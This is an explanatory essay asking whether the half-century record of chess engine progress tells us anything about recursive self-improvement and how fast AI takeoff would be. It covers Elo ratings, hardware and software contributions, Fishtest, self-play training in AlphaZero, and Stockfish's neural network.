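# Computer chess progress as a test of recursive self-improvement

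## What does the argument about chess and self-improvement claim?

Computer chess has one of the longest records of a machine skill rising from beginner's level to far above the best human. The rise took about half a century, with few sudden jumps, and people now cite it in debates about how quickly AI will advance. Some argue that because machines needed decades to climb through the human range in chess, AI in general will probably climb through it slowly too. One reply is that people who expect very fast AI progress often do so because they think AI systems will help to design better ones. Chess engines never did this, so, according to the reply, their history provides no evidence either way about how much it would speed up progress.

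### Engines and ratings

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. A typical position offers about thirty moves, so looking ahead two moves by each side produces about 800,000 positions. Where the search stops, an evaluation function gives each position a number that reflects factors such as material and the safety of the kings. The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side will pick its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score under that assumption. Alpha–beta search avoids much of this work by dropping a move, without examining the remaining replies, once the engine finds one reply that makes it worse than an alternative already examined.

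An engine can therefore get stronger by examining more positions in the time allowed or by judging them better. Faster chips let it examine more positions, as does a search that wastes less effort on bad lines. Better judgement comes from the evaluation function. The programmers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, wrote its evaluation function by hand until August 2020, when they added a small neural network. They removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in July 2023. Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second on a single thread of a notebook computer in tests by Pohl (2026), who runs a website for engine matches.

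The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. A fixed gap in Elo points means a fixed expected score between two players, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If the stronger player leads by D points, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games. A lead of 400 raises this to about 91. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so a 200-point lead gives the same expected score between two beginners as between two world-class engines.

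An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. Pohl had Stockfish 19 play 3,000 games against Stockfish 16, a version from June 2023. Stockfish 16 scored 36.9 percent, but 58.4 percent of the games were draws, so it won fewer than 8 games in 100 and lost about 34. Applying the formula in reverse to that score gives a gap of about 93 rating points, and Pohl's list shows 94.

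Elo ratings compare players only within the pool in which they play, so Stockfish 18 has different ratings on different lists. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, listed it at 3612. Pohl lists it at 3875, on a scale that he anchors by setting Stockfish 19 to 3905. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists it at 4093, but for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. Banks advises readers to consult several lists. Pohl labels his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he holds that engines have had no realistic human-scale ratings since they became superhuman. The trend within one list is therefore more informative than the level on any of them.

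### The outline of the record

In 1951 Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game of chess, which he worked through by hand on paper. Around 1957, Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote the first complete program to run on a computer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts its rating at about 800, the level of a human beginner. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match. Ordinary programs on ordinary hardware were still well behind. The Swedish Chess Computer Association matched programs against one another from 1984 to 2023, and the best one on its list was rated 2418 at the end of 1997. The top of the Swedish list passed the best human ratings in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558. As of November 2026, the main list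 of CCRL, a volunteer testing group, rates Stockfish at about 3650. Stockfish's release notes (2026) report a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18.

How long chess programs took to go from beginner to superhuman depends on the start and end dates chosen. AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence about the course of AI, counts about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The 2006 date is based on thousands of recorded games, but the 1957 date is less certain. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the ratings of early programs and took its figure from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who did not give his source. Another published graph shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950, before any program could play a full game. Using Deep Blue's victory as the end date would shorten the period by nine years, but one short match does not establish that the machine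 had the higher rating.

The evidence that progress was gradual is strongest from 1984 onwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* checked the Swedish ratings for jumps that would have taken at least ten years at the previous pace, and found none between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of earlier progress. Part of it came from the association's move to faster computers, in the same year that a much stronger version of Rybka appeared. From 1984 to 2020 the top rating rose by 1,942 points, an average of 54 a year.

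### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long that period lasts. The idea that it might be very short goes back to a 1965 paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky (2013) uses to open *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

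The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's ability helps to produce more able AI systems, which then do the same. Good's machine sets off this process because it excels at everything, including designing machines. A system that excels at one activity doesn't set it off unless that activity helps to build its successor.

Even if machines can design other machines, an intelligence explosion need not follow. Good gave no argument about how much better each new machine would be than the last. Yudkowsky treats this as the open question and illustrates it with a nuclear pile, in which each fission releases neutrons that may set off further fissions. The reaction grows on its own if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies down if it leads to fewer. He offers the pile as a simple case to start from, not as an argument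 by analogy, and then sets out three positions on what happens when AI systems apply their abilities to AI research.

On the most pessimistic view of the returns, most problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI working to improve itself would gain a little, gain much less from reinvesting that, and soon stall. A middle view is based on the world economy, which is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI systems would gradually join that economy and speed up its growth, perhaps until it doubled in between a month and a year, but no single system would get far ahead of the rest. On the third view, called "hard takeoff", the first system with sustained returns would rewrite its own software, or acquire far more hardware, and improve vastly within a short time.

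The reply about chess uses a form of reasoning already found in Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff. He argues that agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but humans could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, and because these changes are crucial, human history would understate how fast an AI's abilities could grow.

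### How chess came to serve as evidence

Yudkowsky listed the competence of chess programs over time, human evolution and the growth of computing power among the phenomena that people had cited as evidence on these returns. He wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In the same year, MIRI published a report by Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher, on progress in six areas of computing, including chess and Go programs. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* says that the institute collected the data to shed light on intelligence explosion microeconomics, the question named after Yudkowsky's paper. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades.

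Grace later became the primary author of AI Impacts' estimate that chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range. The project's companion study of discontinuities was part of a wider search for technologies that had jumped ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts does not draw a conclusion about takeoff from chess in either piece. That conclusion requires a further inference, that because chess programs improved gradually through the human range and beyond it, AI as a whole will too.

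That step assumes that whatever set the pace in chess will also set the pace during a takeoff. The assumption has some appeal because chess demands planning and judgement, and researchers long regarded it as a model problem for machine intelligence. The chess record also covers the range of ability that matters for takeoff, from ordinary human play to well past the best human. Few other skills had such a record when Grace collected her data. The record also resembles what the pessimistic view of returns describes, since ratings rose in a nearly straight line while the computing power available to engines multiplied many times over.

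### The reply in premises

The reply goes after the assumption about pace. It turns on a distinction between two kinds of resource for progress. An exogenous input is a resource, such as chips or programmers, whose supply does not depend on the capability that it helps to improve. An endogenous input is one whose supply grows with that capability. When the endogenous input is research effort, the result is a research loop: greater capability raises the research effort that produces further capability. Suppose that every 100 points of Elo had also made an engine a better programmer of chess engines, and that its authors had put it to work on the next version. Chess would then have had a research loop. With the distinction in hand, the reply runs:

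1. Chess engines improved through exogenous inputs. Faster chips and better programs came from people and industries outside the engine, and a stronger engine did not increase their supply.
2. The mechanism for fast takeoff in question, recursive self-improvement, needs an endogenous input, because AI systems must themselves add to the research that improves them.
3. A record of progress in the absence of a mechanism provides no evidence about how progress would go in its presence.
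4. The chess record therefore provides no evidence on whether recursive self-improvement would make takeoff fast.

One version of this reply, from online discussion of AI timelines, imagines an Elo-like rating for skill at AI development. Its writer accepts the chess record as a guide to the effect of growing resources: better software and hardware that became 100 to 1,000 times more powerful each decade together added a steady 400 or so Elo points per decade. But the writer expects AI progress to speed up noticeably as systems approach the rating of a skilled human developer. Chess is a poor comparison at that point, the writer argues, because skill at AI development helps make the next system, while skill at chess contributes nothing to making engines.

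The conclusion removes one reason to expect a slow takeoff but gives no reason to expect a fast one, since a research loop with poor returns would stall, as the pessimistic view predicts. It also does not cover every route to a fast takeoff. A sudden leap from a single discovery, with no AI contribution to research, would not depend on the mechanism that chess lacked.

The premises need different kinds of checking. Whether engines improved through exogenous inputs is a historical question, and the history is well documented. Since 2013, the volunteers who develop Stockfish have publicly tested proposed changes over tens of thousands of games against a reference version, and they keep a change only if the results pass a statistical test. The premise is more doubtful where an engine's own games help train its successor. The claim that recursive self-improvement needs an endogenous input follows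 from the definition, but how much such an input changes the speed of progress is a mathematical question, which can be studied by comparing growth curves with and without the loop. The premise about absent mechanisms is the hardest to settle with data. A record without a research loop might still contain a measurement of something that affects how the loop would behave, such as how much improvement a given amount of extra research produces. In that case, "no evidence" would be too strong.

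## What made chess engines stronger?

The claim that chess engines improved through exogenous inputs covers several resources. Engines ran on general-purpose processors and, in a few cases, on special chess chips. Their programmers devised ways of searching and scoring positions, and took other methods from statistics and machine learning. More recently, volunteers have lent their computers for testing. Whether each input was exogenous depends on whether stronger engines increased its supply.

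### Processors and chess chips

The computing power that chess programs used grew by about 38 percent a year between 1957 and 2019, a hundred-million-fold rise, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Most of that growth came from chips that manufacturers developed for other customers. Yudkowsky points out that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors, and chess players were a negligible part of the market that paid for this. Chipmaking has its own feedback loop, because engineers need computers to design a processor with two billion transistors, but a chess engine that gains 500 rating points is no better at designing circuits.

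Deep Blue's hardware is a harder case because IBM made it for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chess chips. In a search twelve plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), software on the processors handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four. Positions multiply so quickly with depth that the chips examined more than 99 percent of them. The machine averaged 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position, so Hsu put Deep Blue's sustained speed at the equivalent of about 8 trillion instructions a second.

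Each Deep Blue chess chip had only 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as a Pentium II, the top PC processor of the time, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*. The chips were fast because Hsu's design put move generation, evaluation and search control directly into circuitry. He had worked on chess machines since the mid-1980s and spent three years at IBM on the first version of this chip. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by finding its weaknesses, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed, and during the 1997 match they adjusted the weights of positional features between games. They could see from the machine's games where it played badly, but they had to work out the fixes themselves.

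### Search and evaluation

Chess programs follow a basic plan that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed in 1949. Programmers later found ways to make them play much better on the same hardware. Alpha–beta search lets a program look about twice as deep if it usually examines the best moves first. A program that stops searching in the middle of an exchange may count a captured queen and miss the recapture, so quiescence search follows captures beyond the normal depth limit until the position is quiet.

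Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Four more plies can multiply the number of positions by a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four. At face value, this one idea improved play as much as a computer 250 to 500 times faster would have. Moravec (1998), however, gave more weight to hardware in *Robot*. He attributed the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring and, especially, a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences they could explore.

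Some methods came from outside chess. Stockfish took its neural network from programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and its developers use a statistical test that grew out of quality control during the Second World War. Both methods would have been just as easy to obtain if chess engines had been weak.

Open-source engines have contributed to later engines by giving programmers code to read. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, said that it would be nowhere near as strong without ideas from two open-source engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT (quoted at length in Grace, 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Houdart could tell from their results that the code was worth studying, but earlier programmers had come up with the ideas, and he still had to understand them and build them into his own engine. Most fields of engineering accumulate knowledge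 in this way, without their products doing any of the research.

### How Fishtest sifts changes

Most ideas for improving an engine fail, and people are poor at guessing which ones will work. Stockfish's developers therefore test their changes on a shared system called Fishtest.

A developer submits a change to the code, such as a different rule for abandoning unpromising lines. Volunteers' computers download the altered version and the current one and play them against each other, alternating colors. Each side gets ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. The computers send the results to a server, which compares two hypotheses about how the change affects the engine's Elo rating. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's wiki, lists one pair of hypotheses, that the change lowers the rating by half a point and that it raises the rating by a point and a half.

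As results come in, the server calculates how many times more likely they are if the change is good than if it is bad. If the designers accept a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the change passes when this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.05) and fails when it falls to 1 to 19. Between those limits, the computers keep playing. A change that passes goes on to slower games, with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. The two hypotheses in this second test are gains of 0.25 and 1.75 points. If the change passes again, the project's maintainers can add it to Stockfish, and later changes must then beat the new version.

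These tests can detect very small improvements. According to the wiki page, making the program 1 percent faster adds about 2.1 points in the fast games and 1.4 in the slower ones. A speed-up of 0.24 percent has an even chance of passing the fast test, because 0.24 × 2.1 is about 0.5 points, halfway between the two hypotheses. A speed-up of 0.70 percent has the same chance of passing the slower test.

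Detecting such gains takes a lot of computing. One Elo point raises the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points. If 60 percent of games end in draws, a match of fixed length would need about 190,000 games for a one-point gain to be twice the sampling error. Fishtest often needs far fewer because it stops each test as soon as the evidence is clear enough.

Each test pits a changed version of Stockfish against the current one, but a stronger current version doesn't provide more computers or more ideas for changes. If anything, testing takes more computing time as play gets stronger, because gains shrink and smaller gains take more games to detect. The same 1 percent speed-up, for example, gains fewer points in slower games, where both versions play better.

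### Dividing the gains between hardware and software

Progress in chips and programming ideas did not depend on how strong the engines were, except perhaps indirectly. How much each contributed still matters for the debate about takeoff, because AI systems that could do research might improve software immediately, while hardware improvements would take longer because they require new chips and factories.

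Across the six areas Grace studied, including factoring large numbers and simulating physics, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, or about a third to a half of the total. For chess alone, she found the evidence consistent with hardware supplying about half of the 50 points gained each year, but called the estimates "very noisy".

Grace collected evidence on how much faster hardware raises chess ratings. In the 1970s, Belle's creator had versions of the Bell Labs chess machine that searched to different depths play each other. Searching one ply deeper, which takes about six times the speed, added around 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. In 2008, the Swedish association adopted computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, which raised the average rating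 by 120 points. After subtracting the likely effects of the extra cores and the new operating system, Grace attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubling in speed. Chess forum users usually estimate that a doubling adds 60 points.

Thompson and colleagues attribute much more of the improvement to hardware. They compared the ratings of programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used, and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of computing power. At that rate, growth in computing power of 38 percent a year would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually.

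However, this is a correlation, and software was improving over the same years, so a comparison based on computing power alone attributes much of software's contribution to hardware. The remaining 12 percent reflects how far programs departed from the joint trend, so it is not an upper limit on what software contributed.

Running a newer program at the speed of an older computer avoids this problem. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did so with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Hippke limited how many positions it could search, ran 10,000 matches against slower copies of it and older engines, and matched the speeds to those of historical processors. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a PC processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 2,850, Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue. By this measure, better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress,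 or between 100 and 1,000 times the computing power.

The experiment did not use an actual 486. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was "almost unheard of" in machines of that period. Memory and related differences seem to have contributed about a factor of two, which is small next to a gain of at least a hundredfold. The advantage of the newer program shrinks on the much slower computers of the 1980s, because no algorithm can do much when it can search so few positions.

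Yudkowsky had earlier compared Deep Blue with Deep Rybka 3, a leading PC program from 2008. He rated Deep Blue at around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and Deep Rybka 3 at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. On those figures, the newer program was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. Both hardware figures look too low. Deep Blue's 480 chess chips did the equivalent of about 8 trillion instructions a second, so the 11.8 billion appears to cover only its ordinary processors. The 2.4 billion equals the clock speed of one core in Deep Rybka's four-core PC.

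With both figures corrected, the PC was probably still more than a hundred times slower than Deep Blue, which makes the case for better software stronger than Yudkowsky's own numbers did. The exact ratio is uncertain because Hsu's 8 trillion is what an ordinary computer would need to imitate Deep Blue's chips, and a program written for a PC can score positions with less computation.

### Adapting to bigger machines

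A newer engine may beat an older one on a modern computer because its algorithms are better on hardware of any speed, or because it was written for computers that the older engine's programmers never had. Modern engines, for example, use large amounts of memory to store positions they have already examined, and Stockfish makes good use of many processor cores. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) how much of the apparent progress in software was this sort of adaptation. He wanted to know how easily research effort improves software, and chess offered a long record with a consistent measure of performance.

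Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, each a leading program of its time. In the first, the old engine would run on its original hardware, and the experimenter would find out how little computing power the new engine needed to beat it. This would measure improvement at the task the old engine was designed for. In the second, the new engine would run on modern hardware, and the old engine would get as much computing power as it needed to match it. This would measure improvement and adaptation together. If the new engine could win with a hundredth of the old hardware, for example, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware, adaptation would account for the difference between the 100-fold and 10,000-fold figures. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment.

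Hippke's results already covered most of the match on old hardware. On one reading, they show that a modern engine could have equalled Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer world championship, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Hardware improved by far more than a thousandfold over the same period, so measured against 1995 play, it contributed much more than software.

Modern hardware proved harder to test because the old engine hardly ever scores against the new one. In a 2021 trial on a rented server, Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 940 points behind. Stockfish was rated 3,630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating came to about 2,690, compared with 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. About 200 times more computing power had therefore gained Rebel 274 points. Stockfish on the server was 1,215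 points stronger than Rebel on the Pentium, so hardware accounted for 23 percent of the gap and software for 77 percent.

The shares of the gain credited to hardware and software change if the software upgrade is counted first. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 reached a rating of about 3,000 at half the speed of a Pentium 200, and about 3,400 on a modern PC. The Swedish list's best program of 1997 was rated 2,418, so software then accounts for nearly 600 of the roughly 1,000 points gained, or about 60 percent.

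The order in which hardware and software are upgraded matters because each program gains less from each successive doubling of computing. When testers let the engine Houdini 3 examine 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, it gained 303 rating points. Going from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. More speed would help an old program little once it is running on a modern machine, so most of the remaining improvement must come from software.

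The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining about 20,000 positions per move, compared with Rebel's 16 million, an 800-fold reduction. At the 1995 level, the reduction was about 50-fold. Adaptation would make the reduction grow with the computing power available, but these figures come from different pairs of engines, and Stockfish 13 has a neural network that Stockfish 8 lacked.

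Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. When Stockfish 13's computing power was cut by a factor of about 30, it still played level with Stockfish 3, although this figure comes from only ten games. Because the two factors are so close, adaptation to faster hardware seems to have mattered little in this case, in contrast to the previous comparison. However, PCs became only about eight times faster between 2013 and 2021, so programmers had much less to adapt to than between 1995 and 2021.

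Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that developers had gained by using large computers, such as tables of solved endgames, because it would exaggerate the returns to human research. This is difficult with Stockfish because many of its details were kept after passing tests on Fishtest that needed far more computing power than programmers had in 1994. Stockfish 8 might play at Kasparov's level on a 486, but those programmers could not have produced it just by thinking harder. Some of the progress in software therefore depended on better hardware. The hardware and software improvements still came from outside the engine, but software's share of the progress doesn't measure the contribution of programmers alone.

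### Popularity and money

Engine strength did affect the supply of some inputs by attracting interest. IBM, for example, would probably have been less interested in Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, if it had played at the level of a club amateur. In 1988 Hsu's team won a prize for Deep Thought's grandmaster-level play. It was also the first program to defeat a grandmaster, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. In 1989 IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell to build a chess computer, and gave them more colleagues, time to design a new chip and a supercomputer to run it with.

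Houdini attracted help on a smaller scale. In the interview that Grace quotes, Houdart said that people around the world sent him positions that Houdini played badly, and that some fans had donated hardware for testing. Fishtest also runs on donated computer time, and volunteers are presumably more willing to give it to the leading engine than to a mediocre one. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that an engine's strength had no effect on the resources used to improve it.

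The effect was probably weak, though. Much of this interest goes to whichever engine is at the top, however strong it is. If every engine gained 300 points, the same one would still lead, and its authors would have no obvious reason to expect more volunteers. An engine that overtakes its rivals may also draw helpers away from them, which speeds up one project without adding much to the field. The achievements that brought in the most money, such as the first win against a grandmaster or the world champion, could not be repeated. Once PC programs were stronger than any human, further gains made little difference to most people who wanted a strong opponent.

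The ratings show no clear sign that publishing engines' code had a strong effect. Yudkowsky believed that chess algorithms had improved especially fast since programmers began to do so. Grace looked for such a burst but found no clear gain in ratings between the 2008 jump and 2013. Her data end in 2013, the year Fishtest began, so they can't rule out a larger effect from the volunteers who joined later.

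Even a much larger effect from popularity would have differed from the process Good described. Popularity could bring in more programmers and more computers for testing, but a stronger engine didn't make the programmers more capable. The number of people willing to work on a chess program in their spare time is also limited, and it doesn't double when the program becomes twice as efficient.

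## Did chess engines ever help to improve themselves?

Engines attracted more helpers as they became popular, but they also contributed to their own development more directly, by playing chess. Since the 1990s, programmers have used engines' games, and the scores engines give to positions, to set the parameters of later versions. If better engines produce data that make the next engines better, then chess had a feedback loop, and the claim that engines improved through outside inputs is at least incomplete.

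Whether this resembles the process Good described depends on what the stronger engine improved. In a training loop, an engine's play supplies data to a training method that people designed and keep fixed, whereas in a research loop the engine would also help design such methods.

### Tuning by self-play

An engine's code contains many numerical constants, such as the bonus for a well-protected king. Fishtest can tune these automatically with a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, gives a simplified version for a single constant. The system plays two games between two copies of the engine, one with the constant slightly above its current value and one with it slightly below. It then moves the constant towards the copy that did better:

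new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses).

Here c is the size of the trial change, r controls how much of it to keep, and the wins and losses are those of the copy with the higher value. Suppose the king bonus is 100, c is 10 and r is 0.02. Copies with bonuses of 110 and 90 play two games, and the copy with 110 wins one and draws the other. The bonus then rises by 10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.2, to 100.2. The result of two games is mostly luck, so the system repeats this over many thousands of games to let the luck tend to cancel out. It also gradually reduces c and r so that the constant settles on a final value.

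The engine's own games determine the new settings, but people decide almost everything else. A contributor chooses which constants to tune, the range allowed for each and the speed of the games. The guide advises contributors to stop a run if the values have barely changed after a few thousand games. SPSA can find a better number for an existing rule about king safety, but it can't write a new rule. Making the engine stronger also doesn't make it better at choosing what to tune.

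### AlphaZero's training cycle

Other programs learned much more than a few constants from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes several that learned how to score positions. One, Meep, started with random weights, trained by playing itself, and then won 13 of 15 games against international masters. All these programs still used alpha–beta search with refinements that programmers had added.

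AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at Google's AI company DeepMind, used neither a handwritten evaluation function nor alpha–beta search. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters. For each position, the network produces a probability for every move and an expected result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeated the following cycle:

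1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a position that the network then scores. The simulations favor moves that the network considers likely, that have scored well so far and that the search has rarely tried.
2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of move probabilities. These are usually better than the network's first guesses because the search has looked ahead.
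3. The program chooses a move using the new probabilities, continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends, and records the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities move closer to those from the search, and its expected results move closer to the actual ones.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a capture with the queen a 60 percent probability, but the search finds that the opponent can recapture. The search then turns to other moves, and the capture ends up with 5 percent of the simulations. After training on many such positions, the network gives bad captures a low probability from the start, so the next search can use more of its 800 simulations on better moves.

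In step 4, training reduces the following quantity, averaged over batches of positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the actual result z with the network's prediction v. If v is 0.2 and the player wins, z is 1 and the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term compares the search's probability π(a) for each move a with the network's probability p(a), and is smallest when they match. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ, and the constant c here sets how strongly.

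DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, which are chips for running neural networks, to play the games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. In nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games and trained for 700,000 steps. It overtook Stockfish 8 after about four hours, or 300,000 steps. Playing the games for those four hours took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

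AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at first and then flattened. The first 300,000 training steps took it from random play to the level of Stockfish. After another 400,000 steps, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. This lead is only a rough guide to how much AlphaZero gained in the later steps, because the match allowed a minute per move, while the ratings during training came from games at one second per move. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's final rating at just below 3500, based on a small graph in the AlphaZero paper.

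Training didn't speed up as AlphaZero got stronger. AlphaZero trained at about 75,000 steps an hour before it overtook Stockfish and about 80,000 afterwards, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the reported times. The stronger network produced better games to learn from, but it didn't add chips or speed up the existing ones.

The improvement was therefore in AlphaZero's data and parameters. People had chosen the network's design, the number of simulations and the training formula, and these stayed the same throughout the run. DeepMind's researchers had also changed the method since AlphaGo Zero, their earlier program for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best version so far, and a newer version took over only if it won more than 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero always used its latest network. Although AlphaGo Zero was superhuman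 at Go, it had no way to suggest this change.

### Why a training loop levels off

Early in training, the network plays so badly that even a short search finds much better moves. As the network learns to choose those moves itself, the search corrects it less. Once the network's moves are close to what a search of 800 simulations would find, another training cycle improves the network only slightly.

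Suppose an engine starts 3,000 points below the best level its training method can reach, and each cycle closes half of the remaining gap. The first cycle adds 1,500 points, the second 750 and the third 375. After six cycles, the engine is only about 47 points below the limit. Each cycle uses a better engine than the last but adds fewer points. Real training is less regular than this, but gains still shrink whenever a fixed method has a limit and progress depends on the remaining distance to it.

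The network's size contributes to that limit, because a fixed number of parameters can store only so much about chess. The rating scale also makes late progress look smaller. Strong programs draw most of their games, and Silver and colleagues note that this tends to compress the Elo scale. AlphaZero may therefore have kept getting better at choosing moves after its rating nearly stopped rising.

People can raise the limit by changing the method, as they did with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's approach. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a new network architecture made Leela more than 100 points stronger than it was with an older network of almost the same size, in 2,000 games at three speeds. By comparison, the 14 months of work between Stockfish 16 and 17 added around 46 points in a similar test. Leela won several online tournaments with the new architecture,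 beating Stockfish in the final of one.

In a research loop, a stronger Leela would have helped to design the new architecture, and the resulting engine would have helped to design the next one. Progress wouldn't have to stop when one training method reached its limit, because the next method could raise that limit, though it might still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

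### Stockfish's neural network

Stockfish's developers used engines as teachers in a different way. They kept alpha–beta search but added a neural network to score positions. Because this search examines so many positions, the network has to be very fast, so the developers used an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. A move usually changes only a small part of the network's input, so the program updates only the affected calculations.

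Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had scored after a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate those scores without searching. Stockfish could then search ahead using these better estimates and score positions more accurately than before. Developers could then train another network on the new scores.

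In 60,000 games on Fishtest, the version of Stockfish with the network scored 63 percent against the version with the handwritten evaluation, a lead of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of 2.1. In 40,000 longer games with eight processor threads each, the lead was 89.5 points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. That figure includes the effect of other changes.

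The jump also appears in software efficiency, or how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of play. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho plotted Stockfish's efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and found a clear jump in 2020, which they attribute to neural-network methods.

Engines supplied data that NNUE depended on, and a stronger engine could score the training positions more accurately, but people designed the network and the program that trained it. The announcement credits 15 people by name for bringing NNUE over from shogi programs. The project also changed Fishtest so that it could test networks. *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from the Chess Programming Wiki, describes how volunteers trained the networks and uploaded them for testing.

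Later versions used far more data from engines. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 13 on billions of positions. For Stockfish 14, they combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela, and called the freedom to do so "essential for the progress made". The same release also had a new network architecture and new training software, so its gain doesn't show how much Leela's data contributed. By Stockfish 18, the training data included more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

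This growth in training data didn't lead to bigger gains with each release. Stockfish 13 gained at least 35 points, Stockfish 18 up to 46 and Stockfish 19 up to 44. These figures are only weak evidence about the loop, because the time between releases varies, developers changed other parts of the engine, and more frequent draws make later gains look smaller. But the figures show no sign of feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate.

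### How much feedback was there?

Chess engines helped to improve themselves by producing good training data. A stronger engine scores positions more accurately, and an engine that needs half as much computation to reach a given standard can score twice as many positions on the same computers. Chess therefore had some feedback, and for AlphaZero, feedback accounted for almost all of the improvement from random play to superhuman strength.

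AlphaZero fits a loose definition of recursive self-improvement. Each version of the network helped produce a better version, which then did the same. Someone who takes the definition literally could say that chess tested recursive self-improvement in 2017 and the process levelled off within hours.

But AlphaZero's improvement levelled off because people had fixed its training method. Good's machine was supposed to be better than people at designing machines, so it could have changed the method. AlphaZero could learn to choose better moves, but it could not enlarge its network or switch to an architecture that learned faster. So neither its rapid rise nor its plateau is evidence that a research loop would do the same.

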